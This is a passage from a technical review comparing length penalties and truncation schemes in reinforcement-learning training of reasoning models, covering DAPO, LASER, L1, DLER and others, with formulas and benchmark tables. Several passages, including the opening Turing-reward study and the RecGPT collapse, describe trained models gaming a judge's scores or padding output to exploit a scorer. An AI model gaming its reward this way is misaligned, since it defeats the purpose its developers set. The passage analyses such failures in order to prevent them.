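Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use a ceiling that does come into play. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write what a particular person would say next, in chats with an AI assistant or in Reddit discussions. A judge model compares the output with the person's real message and scores from 1 to 7 which of them looks more human. The reward is

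$$\frac{\min(\text{score},5)-1}{6}$$

so it levels off at 0.67. They capped the score at 5 because early runs had produced text that the judge considered substantially more human than the real messages, which they took for reward hacking.

The length penalty depends on the ratio r between the output's length and the real message's. Within a tolerance band it is zero. Outside the band it grows linearly with the relative violation, up to a ceiling:

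$$p=\min\left(\lambda_{\text{short}}\,v_{\text{short}}+\lambda_{\text{long}}\,v_{\text{long}},\;p_{\text{cap}}\right)$$

Here $v_{\text{long}}$ is $(r-r_{\max})/r_{\max}$ for outputs above the band, and $v_{\text{short}}$ is $(r_{\min}-r)/r_{\min}$ for outputs below it.

| | Reddit | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance band for r | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Weight on short outputs | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Weight on long outputs | 0.15 | 0.20 |
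| Ceiling | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Ratio at which a long output reaches the ceiling | 2.9 | 4.2 |

A Reddit comment three times as long as the real one receives the same 0.25 penalty as one ten times as long, so beyond that point only the judge's lower scores for rambling and the 1,024-token generation limit restrict length. One point on the judge's scale is worth 0.17. If a very long Reddit comment could raise the score from 3 to 5, it would gain 0.33 and lose 0.25, increasing the total reward. In the chat setting, the maximum penalty is 0.40, which would exceed the same gain.

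Human judges picked the trained model's chat messages over the real ones 57% of the time, and its Reddit comments 50% of the time. The ablations in the main text vary the information the model has about the user, so they don't measure how much the length penalty contributed to these results.

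## Ramps, bonuses and target lengths

Every training run cuts outputs off at some maximum length, and its designers have to choose how to reward the truncated ones. The default is to treat them as wrong answers. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that this makes the reward noisy. A policy might reason soundly for 20,000 tokens and reach the limit two lines before the answer. Training then makes every step of that reasoning less likely, although the same steps would have received full reward in an output that reached the answer slightly sooner.

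### DAPO's filter and ramp

DAPO trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B on math problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It first tried *overlong filtering*, which leaves the tokens of truncated rollouts out of the update. Training became more stable, and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%.

They then introduced *soft overlong punishment*, a ramp that begins before the limit. It adds this term to the reward:

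$$R_{\text{length}}(L)=\begin{cases}0 & L\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-L}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<L\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1 & L>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

The generation limit $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens, and the ramp width $L_{\text{cache}}$ is 4,096 tokens. The penalty therefore starts at 16,384 tokens and grows by about 0.00024 with each additional token.

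| Length in tokens | Length term | Correct answer earns | Wrong answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Even the longest correct answer scores 0, which is higher than the best wrong answer's −1. The ramp lowers the reward for a correct answer of 20,000 tokens from 1 to 0.12. Without it, the reward would not favor shorter correct answers below the cutoff.

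Even with the ramp, the reward drops by 2 at the cutoff, because a rollout that finishes just in time with a correct answer earns 0 and one cut off before its answer earns −2. But the ramp can move outputs away from the limit, so that fewer are cut off.

DAPO also discards any prompt whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, a step called dynamic sampling. When all the rollouts are right, only length could separate their rewards, but DAPO discards those groups. The ramp therefore acts only on prompts that the policy gets right in some rollouts and wrong in others.

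*DAPO* lists its AIME 2024 scores as it adds one technique after another. The score rises from 38% to 41% when the ramp is added and reaches 50% with the complete system. Each score averages 32 attempts at the test, which reduces random variation in the answers but not between training runs. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to reproducing DAPO with the open-source training library verl, the full system scored 52%. It scored 50% without dynamic sampling, compared with 42% in the original. Without token-level loss as well (a change in how the update weights tokens from long and short outputs), it scored 44%, compared with 41% originally. These last two differences are at least as large as the three-point rise with the ramp, so the ramp's effect on accuracy is uncertain.

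The guide also says that most of the original experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because the filter and the ramp overlap, and that verl implements only the ramp.

### The objection to masking

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze disputes that ramps and masks overlap at all. A ramp lowers the reward for long outputs, so training makes them less likely, whereas a mask removes them from the update, so a policy that rambles until the cutoff isn't trained to stop. Users of the finished model won't have a filter that hides its overlong answers.

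kalomaze's other complaint concerns the baseline. DAPO computes the group-relative advantages first and masks afterwards, so the truncated rollouts still affect the mean and standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, two wrong ones and four truncated rollouts that count as wrong. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, which gives the right answers an advantage of +1.73 and all the others −0.58. Without a mask, these eight numbers sum to zero. With the mask, only the four finished rollouts remain, and their advantages sum to +2.31. Had the trainer computed the advantages from those four alone, they would have been +1 and −1.

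In this example, the finished outputs gain probability on balance, so masking may well shorten outputs as a side effect. kalomaze acknowledges that this sometimes happens, but it isn't guaranteed, and the size of the effect depends on the mix of problems and on how long the policy's outputs are at that point in training. Hard problems tend to need long reasoning, so masking also removes more of the evidence about them.

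kalomaze's post cites Open-R1, a Hugging Face project, as a cautionary case. Its developers called overlong filtering essential to stability. They later saw the training reward rise while test scores fell, and attributed this to batches that were too small. kalomaze suspects that the filtering was the cause, but admits that too many other things varied to prove it.

The experimental evidence for masking is also thin, consisting only of DAPO's six-point gain over punishing truncated rollouts. kalomaze suggests using the ramp alone, fine-tuning the model on short successful outputs before reinforcement learning, or going back to counting truncated rollouts as failures, which DAPO's developers found noisy. The ramp alone is the least disputed option, and it is what verl provides.

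### Weaker and smoother ramps

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, uses DAPO's ramp with a maximum penalty of 0.1. A well-formatted answer receives 0.1 and a correct one another 0.9, so the full penalty is a ninth of the difference between right and wrong. In DAPO it is half. Using the whole width of the ramp therefore increases expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points under DAPO's rewards, or about 11 points under Magistral's.

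The smaller penalty suits its purpose of signaling that the cutoff is near. Mistral did not want the reasoning to be brief, and the system prompt told the model to think "as long as you want".

A straight ramp goes from no marginal penalty to the full one at a single token. A cosine curve makes the change gradual. Yeo and colleagues (2025) proposed a length reward with a cosine shape, and others have since adapted the idea. In its simplest form, a half-cosine ramp that starts at T, has width w and rises to P is

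$$\frac{P}{2}\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi(L-T)}{w}\right)$$

A quarter of the way along the ramp, the cosine penalty is 15% of its maximum, P, compared with 25% for a straight ramp. The two are equal at the midpoint, and at three quarters the cosine penalty is 85% of P instead of 75%. The cosine curve is steepest in the middle, where each extra token adds 1.57 times as much penalty as on the straight ramp. It is nearly flat at both ends, so small overruns add little penalty, and slightly shortening an output near the top of the ramp barely reduces its penalty.

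The multi-turn penalty in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* follows a partly linear, partly cosine curve of this kind once a turn exceeds 2,000 tokens. Its developers added it because whole attempts often exceeded a limit of 25,000 tokens. But the penalty applies to each turn separately, so an agent that takes 20 turns of 1,500 tokens uses 30,000 tokens and is not penalized. Training also discards attempts above a total length, so the attempts that most need shortening provide no training signal, much as under DAPO's filter. The main experiments compare ways of training the agents and don't isolate the penalty's effect, so they can't show whether it worked.

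### A bonus for staying under a target

Ramps near the generation limit leave most outputs alone. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, wanted shorter reasoning throughout, so they set a target far below the limit. They had found that simply lowering the limit shortened outputs but gave a long correct answer the same reward as a wrong one. Their method, LASER, pays a bonus instead:

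$$R = C + \alpha\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{correct and } L\le L_T]$$

$C$ is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format. The second term is α for a correct answer within the target length $L_T$, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5, a correct answer earns 1.5 within the target and 1 beyond it. The generation limit was 16,384 tokens, so with a target of 4,096 the policy could still finish a 10,000-token solution and earn 1 if it was correct.

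Apart from a constant, this is the step penalty from the table of shapes, applied only to correct answers. Like any step penalty, it favors shorter answers only when a group contains correct answers both above and below the target length.

A variant called LASER-D sets a different target for easy, medium and hard problems. It sorts problems by the share of rollouts that are correct, with boundaries at one third and two thirds. At regular intervals, such as every 20 training steps, it samples answers to a few hundred problems and picks the smallest target length $l$ for which

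$$P_l\cdot C_{\min}\ge 1$$

$P_l$ is the share of answers in that difficulty class that fit within $l$ tokens, and $C_{\min}$ is the smallest number of correct answers that puts a problem in the class. With eight rollouts per problem, $C_{\min}$ is 6 for easy problems, 3 for medium ones and 1 for hard ones. The aim is for at least one correct answer to fit.

An easy problem's target needs to cover only a sixth of the policy's answers, so most correct answers miss the bonus and the pressure to shorten is strong. A medium problem's target covers a third. A hard problem's target has to cover every sampled answer, so nearly every correct one earns the bonus and length hardly matters. As the policy's answers to easy problems get shorter, so does their target, until it reaches a minimum that the designer sets (also written $L_T$). The extra sampling adds 3.5% to the computation.

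Another variant, LASER-DE, also reduces the penalty for wrong answers longer than the target length. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a policy should continue exploring when it hasn't reached the correct answer.

They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with each method and tested it on MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. The sigmoid in the table is Arora and Zanette's penalty at the strength that gave the best average accuracy.

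| Method | Average of four tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.9%, 10,177 tokens | 28.9%, 15,956 tokens |
| Sigmoid, α = 0.1 | 55.1%, 3,402 tokens | 29.0%, 6,301 tokens |
| LASER, target 2,048 | 57.1%, 2,895 tokens | 29.2%, 4,815 tokens |
| LASER, target 4,096 | 58.7%, 3,636 tokens | 31.0%, 5,915 tokens |
| LASER, target 8,192 | 60.2%, 4,509 tokens | 31.5%, 6,589 tokens |
| LASER-D, minimum target 4,096 | 60.3%, 3,520 tokens | 34.2%, 5,750 tokens |
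| LASER-DE, minimum target 4,096 | 59.5%, 3,577 tokens | 35.0%, 5,789 tokens |

LASER-D matched the average accuracy of the most accurate LASER run while using 22% fewer tokens, which is the best evidence that separate targets help. The differences on AIME are less impressive than they look, because three points is about one problem. Some of the accuracy gain over the original model may also come from the extra math training, regardless of the length reward.

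Most of the sigmoid's loss in accuracy came on the easier problems. On MATH500 it scored 77.0%, against 83.9% for the original model and 84.2% for LASER-D. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its comparison within the group, which rewards a shorter answer however short the answers already are. A LASER policy gets no extra reward for shortening an answer that is already under the target.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, LASER-D raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 75.4% and cut tokens from 8,213 to 3,315. Plain LASER reached 73.6% with 4,158 tokens. LASER-DE was the only variant tested on the 32-billion-parameter model, where it lowered accuracy from 80.95% to 79.83% and cut tokens by 38%.

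They also used a language model to classify the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning steps during training with LASER-DE. The share of backtracking steps fell from over 30% to just above 10%, while the shares for checking results and working through cases stayed about the same. This fits the view that much of what the training removed was redundant, though the evidence relies on another model's labels.

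### Exact and maximum targets

LASER's targets exist only in the reward, and a user can't choose them. L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), puts a target length in each prompt and trains the policy to follow it. Liu and colleagues describe two versions. L1-Exact charges for missing the target in either direction:

$$R = C-\alpha\,|L-L_T|$$

L1-Max treats the target as a maximum and gives a correct answer

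$$R=\operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(L_T-L)+\delta,\;0,\;1\big)$$

where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1, and δ is the reward for landing exactly on the target. A wrong answer earns 0. (Liu and colleagues print the length difference the other way round, which would reward overshooting.)

Suppose a prompt specifies a length of 3,000 tokens and the policy reaches the right answer after 800. Take α = 0.0003, δ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for correctness. Under L1-Exact, stopping at 800 tokens earns 0.34. Adding any 2,200 tokens raises the reward to 1, as long as the answer stays correct. Under L1-Max, stopping at 800 earns 1 and padding to 3,000 earns only 0.5.

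In this example, L1-Max gives a correct answer longer than 4,667 tokens a reward of 0, the same as a wrong one. Under L1-Exact, a wrong answer can even outscore a correct one, because a wrong answer that hits the target length earns 0, while a correct one that misses it by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than 0.

Liu and colleagues ran L1-Max on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a target of 1,024 tokens, it averaged 47.5% over the four tests using 959 tokens, and with a target of 4,096, it averaged 51.4% using 1,245. Its AIME scores were 15.0% and 20.0%, respectively. These are a competitor's runs of the method, and they used fewer than half the tokens of any LASER run in the same comparison, so they don't show which reward would do better at equal length. Liu and colleagues also found that training was stable with a generation limit of 4,096 tokens but not with 16,384. They attribute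 this to the wider range of targets, which leaves the policy too few examples of each to train on.

### Why a one-sided limit is safer

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) argues against exact length targets in general, because a policy rewarded for approaching a set number of tokens can fill the space with repetition. The report describes a system that predicts a shopper's next search from what they have viewed and bought. Its policy writes a short rationale and then a search query. The developers wanted the rationale to be no longer than the request needed, and they valued a shorter one only if the query was still good.

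None of the report's experiments uses an exact target, so this is an argument, not a finding. Earlier results partly support it. In *Train Long, Think Short*, answers were longer when the reward rose up to the target than when it was flat below the target. But Singhal and colleagues trained on length alone and got partly useful text, though perhaps only because of the KL penalty, which both DAPO and Magistral leave out.

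RecGPT-Mobile-V2 charges only for the excess. Each rollout gets a quality score Q between 0 and 1, partly from a judge model that doesn't see the length of the rationale. Rollouts that pass a quality threshold and some fixed checks then compete on length. Their reward is

$$R=Q\,e^{-\lambda c},\qquad c=\frac{\max(0,\,L-B)}{B}$$

where L counts the tokens in the rationale, B is the budget for that input and λ sets the strength. With a budget of 20 tokens and λ = 0.2, rationales of 12 and 20 tokens both keep the full Q, while one of 40 tokens keeps 82% of it. The budget comes from the shorter end of the acceptable rollouts for the same input. If fewer than two rollouts are acceptable, or they are all equally long, length plays no part.

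The developers compared several rewards, starting from the same model each time. A hard failure is an output that breaks a fixed rule, such as by giving no usable query or naming a product that nothing in the shopper's history supports.

| Reward | Query quality | Hard failures | Median rationale, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.5% | 8.5% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 62 |
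| Length penalty on every output | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0 |
| One fixed budget, acceptable outputs only | 74.0% | 3.0% | 42 |
| A budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 24 |
| The same, with λ adjusted during training | 75.7% | 2.6% | 20 |
| The same, multiplying Q instead of subtracting from it | 78.6% | 1.6% | 14 |

The last version also reduces the length pressure whenever it would let a clearly worse query outscore a better one. The penalty on every output looked good at first, with quality at 72.8% and a median of 6 tokens, but then the model stopped writing rationales. Its queries still read well, and the judge rated their wording above the quality-only model's, but they no longer followed from what the shopper had done.

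The version in the next row introduced the budget and the quality threshold together, and either could have prevented the collapse, so the recovery doesn't prove that one-sidedness was responsible. The quality figures also rely on the kind of judge score that the policies had trained on, so they may overstate the quality of the later versions.

At any given moment, the budget for each input penalizes only rationales that exceed it, so a rationale under the budget earns no extra reward for getting shorter. But the budget follows the policy's own shorter outputs. If those shrink, the budget shrinks with them, and a length that was not penalized earlier in training starts to be penalized. A minimum budget slows this down, as does a rule that lowers λ once outputs exceed their budgets by a small enough amount. DAPO's threshold, by contrast, stays at 16,384 tokens however short the outputs become.

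## Hard caps, and how they compare with graded penalties

DAPO's ramp starts some way before the generation limit. A hard cap has no ramp. With a cap of τ tokens, an output of length L earns

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } L\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Researchers call this rule *truncation* because the trainer usually enforces it by stopping generation at τ tokens, which leaves the verifier without a final answer to check. The rule is a step penalty equal to the full reward for a correct answer. LASER's step is smaller, since a correct answer that exceeds the target length loses only its bonus.

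With a hard cap, the designer chooses only one number, the maximum length. A graded penalty also needs a weight, which sets how much accuracy to give up for each token saved. A cap doesn't penalize length below the limit, so under a 4,000-token cap, a 3,900-token style that is right 80% of the time earns a higher average reward than a 500-token style that is right 79% of the time. Truncation also reduces the compute needed for training. LASER and L1-Max need long rollouts to continue so that their final answers can be checked. Under a 4,000-token cap, a rollout that would have reached LASER's limit of 16,384 tokens takes about a quarter as much compute to generate.

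A cap can shorten a policy's outputs even when their average length is already below it, because lengths vary from one rollout to the next. Suppose the lengths of a policy's answers to a problem are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 800 tokens. If they average 3,500 tokens, about 27% of them exceed a 4,000-token cap. If they average 2,400, only about 2% do. The policy therefore gains by moving its average well below the cap, but the gain fades as overruns become rare. The cap is a sharp step for any single output, but the expected penalty is a smooth function of average length, much like a sigmoid.

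### What a cap costs

A hard cap does not penalize padding that stays within the limit, as in the earlier example of a flawed scorer. This matters less with a verifier, because padding does not increase the reward.

The more serious problem is that a hard cap can count correct solutions as failures because they are long. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took solutions of up to 8,000 tokens from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small math model, cut them to 4,000 tokens and ran the verifier again. About 29% of the solutions that had been correct now failed, and most of those had lost only the final answer or the last few steps.

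GRPO can make this worse. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt reach the right answer, seven of them in under 4,000 tokens and one in 4,050. The seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65, whereas a wrong answer gets only −1 in a group where half the answers are wrong. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, consider this a main reason truncation with ordinary GRPO does worse than it could.

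If all eight rollouts in a group exceed the cap, every reward is 0 and the group provides no learning signal. A linear penalty would at least favor the shortest rollout. Rollouts on hard problems exceed the cap most often, so a tight cap removes the signal from many of the problems the policy could learn most from.

Wang and colleagues also trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with plain GRPO under a 4,000-token cap, with no other length term. Average output on five math tests fell from 5,118 tokens to 3,775, and accuracy went from 52.4% to 53.6%. Many experiments with length rewards also train under short caps, so some of the shortening in those experiments may come from the cap.

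The rise in accuracy is doubtful, because the tests stopped every output at 8,000 tokens, which cut off some of the original model's answers. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allowed 32,768 tokens and measured the original DeepScaleR at 40.3% on AIME 2024, compared with the 33.8% measured by Wang and colleagues. The capped model scored 38.8%, which is higher than the original's score only when the original is limited to 8,000 tokens.

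Its accuracy also fluctuated more as training went on and eventually declined. The reported figures come from a checkpoint chosen for its balance of accuracy and length on AIME 2024. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions not covered in training, the model used 1,515 tokens instead of 4,860 and scored 32.5% instead of 35.7%.

Wang and colleagues blame the decline on truncated rollouts whose reasoning was sound. They split each rollout into steps at the blank lines and measure the policy's confidence in each step by the average log-probability of its tokens. They then set the advantage to zero for the 30% of steps with the highest confidence in failed rollouts, so training doesn't make them less likely, and for the 30% with the lowest confidence in correct rollouts, so training doesn't reinforce them. This is a finer-grained version of DAPO's overlong filter, which drops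 whole rollouts.

With this change, the model averaged 54.5% on the math tests with 3,407 tokens, and scored 37.2% on GPQA-Diamond. However, the method also protects wrong steps when the policy assigns them high confidence.

### DLER

Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) argue in *DLER* ("Doing Length Penalty Right") that truncation's poor reputation comes from the training algorithms used with it. The team, which is separate from the one behind LASER, trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled models on 40,000 competition math problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and a cap of 4,000 tokens.

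Before training the 7-billion-parameter model, they measured the variance of its advantages on 512 problems at four caps:

| Cap, in tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage variance | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

They read this as a sign that tight caps make training noisier, which biases GRPO's advantages. But with 16 rollouts, rewards of 0 and 1 can't have a variance above about 0.27, so these figures presumably describe advantages after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. Every group with both right and wrong answers then has a variance of 1, every other group has 0, and the average is the share of mixed groups. If so, the tightest cap raised the share of mixed prompts from 29% to 40%. Some of them would be mixed only because the cap had cut off right answers, so the figures are consistent with the noise explanation but don't prove it.

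The training runs are better evidence that more variance means more bias than the proof in the appendix. The proof relies on the expected value of one over the standard deviation growing with the noise, but it shrinks according to the appendix's own formula.

The first change to the algorithm is *batch-wise normalization*. DLER subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but then standardizes over the whole batch instead of within each group:

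$$A_i=R_i-\operatorname{mean}(\text{group}),\qquad A_i^{\text{norm}}=\frac{A_i-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

In the example, GRPO pushes against the 4,050-token answer 2.65 times as hard as against a wrong answer in an evenly split group. With a shared divisor, the ratio falls to 1.75. In DLER's experiments on AIME 2024, accuracy kept falling under GRPO, but with batch-wise normalization it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at roughly the same length.

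The second change concerns *clipping*. In PPO and GRPO, a token that training favors stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen more than 20% since the rollout was sampled. DLER raises this upper limit to 28%, as DAPO had done. Only about 1% of tokens hit a clipping limit, but many of those at the upper limit are words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. The policy's next-token probabilities had been concentrating on fewer and fewer options, and the higher limit stopped this.

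The third is DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. Under the 4,000-token cap, all 16 rollouts scored zero for nearly half of the prompts at the start of training. Later, all 16 scored one for close to 40% of prompts.

Without dynamic sampling, outputs settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. Liu and colleagues say that the policy had overfitted to easy problems. Easy prompts can't directly push the policy towards short answers, because a group with equal rewards has advantages of zero, but they take up places in the batch that harder prompts with mixed rewards could fill. With dynamic sampling, outputs shrank quickly and then grew again towards the cap. As the policy learned to finish more of the hard problems within the cap, those problems produced groups with mixed rewards and entered training.

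The table compares the trained models with the originals and with the released LASER-DE models. The second column is the plain average of the scores on MATH, AIME 2024, AMC, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.5B | 51.7% | 10,499 | 29.8%, 16,916 tokens |
| LASER-DE, 1.5B | 54.6% | 4,882 | 30.6%, 8,194 tokens |
| DLER, 1.5B | 56.7% | 2,466 | 34.4%, 3,551 tokens |
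| Difficulty-aware DLER, 1.5B | 57.4% | 2,106 | 34.4%, 2,888 tokens |
| Original, 7B | 68.0% | 7,747 | 55.4%, 13,241 tokens |
| LASER-DE, 7B | 67.9% | 3,209 | 55.2%, 5,691 tokens |
| DLER, 7B | 69.7% | 2,405 | 55.6%, 3,230 tokens |
| Difficulty-aware DLER, 7B | 69.5% | 2,167 | 53.9%, 2,878 tokens |

Much of the reduction in length came from wrong answers. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers shrank from an average of 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its right answers from 245 to 108.

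The DLER model has a drawback that average accuracy doesn't show. With 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the original 7-billion-parameter model got at least one right answer on 83.3% of the problems, while the DLER model did so on 75.2%. The DLER model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%. Those 256 short attempts, run in parallel, took 85 seconds per problem, against 221 seconds for the original's 16. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for anyone who can generate many answers at once and recognize the right one. But needing 256 attempts also suggests that a few hard problems the original sometimes solved had become much harder for the capped model to solve.

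The difficulty-aware variant continues training for 150 steps, with the cap lowered to 2,000 tokens for problems that the policy gets right more than half the time and kept at 4,000 for the rest. This shortened outputs by a further 15% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one, which also lost 1.7 points on AIME, about half a problem.

The recipe did less well on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which starts from a higher level. With a cap of 6,000 tokens, output fell from 5,996 tokens to 2,735. Average accuracy didn't change, but the AIME score dropped from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues suspect that public training problems are too easy for this model. They recovered the loss by adding the largest 25% of the parameter changes from training, scaled by 0.7, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME and averaged 3,237 tokens.

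### One recipe, four penalties

Liu and colleagues kept the DLER recipe and changed the reward to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the algorithm. They compared truncation with a cosine penalty, L1-Max and LASER on the 7-billion-parameter model, using MATH, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. They plotted accuracy against average length and examined the *frontier*, the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and length.

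Every model on the frontier between accuracy and length was trained with the DLER recipe. Using LASER's reward with this recipe produced higher accuracy than the released LASER-D and LASER-DE models, with outputs of similar or shorter length. Changing the penalty moved a model along the frontier, towards shorter or more accurate answers, but not beyond it. Truncation was at least competitive with the other penalties and took the least training time.

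The comparison with the released LASER models is good evidence that the algorithm matters, because the simpler reward did better once the training around it improved. The evidence that a penalty's shape only moves a model along the frontier is weaker, since it comes from one model and three math tests, one of which, AIME, has only 30 problems. Two models always share a frontier if the more accurate one also writes more, so a few points scattered by chance could look like a frontier too. Repeated runs would be needed to distinguish a small advantage for one shape from noise.

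All of these experiments also used a verifier, which doesn't reward extra words. The earlier examples show that when the scorer does reward them, the shape of the penalty determines whether padding stops at all. Shape also mattered in Fujikoshi and Okadome's summarization experiment, where the all-or-nothing threshold did worst because it left so many groups with only zeros. Dynamic sampling discards those groups, so DLER's result doesn't contradict theirs. But truncation's good results therefore depend on a trainer that can spare the discarded prompts and a policy that sometimes finishes within the limit.

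Zhao and colleagues provide some independent support. They combined truncation at 3,500 tokens with an even simpler algorithm, which drops the KL penalty and the comparison within the group and replaces the advantage with the raw reward of 0 or 1. Rollouts with a reward of 0 then have no effect on the update, so training becomes ordinary fine-tuning on those of the policy's own outputs that are both correct and short enough. The policy gets no reward for a correct answer that overruns the cap, but it doesn't learn to avoid that answer's reasoning either.

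They compared this with other methods on five math tests:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0%, 10,178 tokens | 73.3%, 8,199 tokens |
| Truncation with GRPO (ThinkPrune) | 56.8%, 2,806 tokens | 69.7%, 4,188 tokens |
| L1 | 57.8%, 2,268 tokens | 67.3%, 2,356 tokens |
| LASER | 59.8%, 4,909 tokens | 72.8%, 3,660 tokens |
| Truncation with the simpler algorithm | 59.9%, 2,186 tokens | 72.8%, 2,454 tokens |

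Two methods in this table use the same kind of reward but differ by about three points of accuracy at both model sizes. This is consistent with DLER's finding that the algorithm is important. However, the models are the same DeepSeek distillations and the training problems come from the same dataset, so the comparison doesn't show whether the finding holds for other kinds of task.

The cap still needed some tuning. A limit of 3,000 tokens shortened outputs fastest but slightly reduced accuracy, while 3,500 matched the accuracy of 4,000 with less computation. How the loss was normalized by length mattered far more, because the loss can favor short answers even though a cap doesn't penalize tokens below the limit. When Zhao and colleagues divided each rollout's contribution by its own length, which gives every token in a short answer more weight, output length and accuracy fell almost to zero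 after about 250 steps. Dividing by the longest length in the batch prevented this.

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, report a clear failure of hard truncation on MiMo-7B-RL, a Xiaomi reasoning model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. They cut outputs only on problems where all eight rollouts were correct, at a target length specific to each problem. Updates exploded in size, accuracy collapsed, and outputs grew longer on average, many of them with meaningless repetition.

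A ramped penalty worked under the same conditions. For each mastered problem, the penalty started at the median length of the policy's correct answers and reached its full value of −1 at the length of the longest one. After 170 steps, outputs were 18.8% shorter and accuracy had fallen by 0.3 points. After 385 steps, outputs were 37.5% shorter and accuracy had fallen by 2.7 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that length penalties have to be soft, but their experiment differs from DLER's in several ways that could matter as much as the hardness of the cap. They used DAPO's higher clipping limit but not batch-wise normalization, and they kept prompts whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed. Their cap also varied by problem. If such a cap follows the policy's own typical length, it keeps cutting off correct answers however short they become, whereas a policy can learn to stay below a fixed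 cap of 4,000 tokens. The collapse shows that truncation can fail badly outside DLER's recipe, but it doesn't show which part of the recipe would have prevented the failure.

A designer can also combine a hard cap with a graded penalty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a penalty that ramps up near the length limit and is weaker on hard problems. If s is the share of rollouts that solve a problem, the penalty on a correct answer is multiplied by $s^{\gamma}$. With γ = 1, a correct answer to a problem that the policy solves a quarter of the time receives a quarter of the usual penalty. Rollouts that reach the limit without finishing always receive the full penalty, so a policy can't use up the length budget on hard problems without being penalized.

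### Tightening the cap in stages

A cap far below the policy's current length immediately makes most rollouts fail. ThinkPrune instead lowers the cap in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Hou and colleagues trained with GRPO on 2,470 competition problems and included the current limit in the prompt. Before each later stage, they compared the previous stage's checkpoints on the AIME problems of 2022 and 2023. They continued from the checkpoint with the shortest outputs among those that had lost no more than a tenth of the original model's accuracy.

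They tested three models, and the table gives averages over MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens |
| Cap of 4,000 | 58.2%, 5,232 tokens | 64.0%, 4,037 tokens | 83.5%, 5,300 tokens |
| Cap of 2,000 | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens |
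| 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

For the two small models, staged training produced shorter outputs and higher accuracy than going straight to 2,000 tokens. For QwQ-32B, it produced shorter outputs but slightly lower accuracy. The staged models also went through three rounds of training instead of one, which may account for some of the difference.

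The starting model made a bigger difference than the schedule. The distilled model had only been trained to imitate a larger model's outputs, so almost any training with a verifier would have improved it, which could hide the cap's harm. DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B had already been trained with a verifier, and they lost 2.5 and 3.2 points under the staged caps. DLER's main results also come from distilled models, so its accuracy gains are a poor guide to how a cap would affect a fully trained model.

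Hou and colleagues also counted words in the distilled model's reasoning before and after training. Phrases that signal hesitation became much rarer per thousand tokens, those that signal checking became slightly rarer, and the language of calculation became a little more common. This is roughly what we would expect if the cap mainly removed waste, though the loss of some checking may explain part of the lost accuracy.

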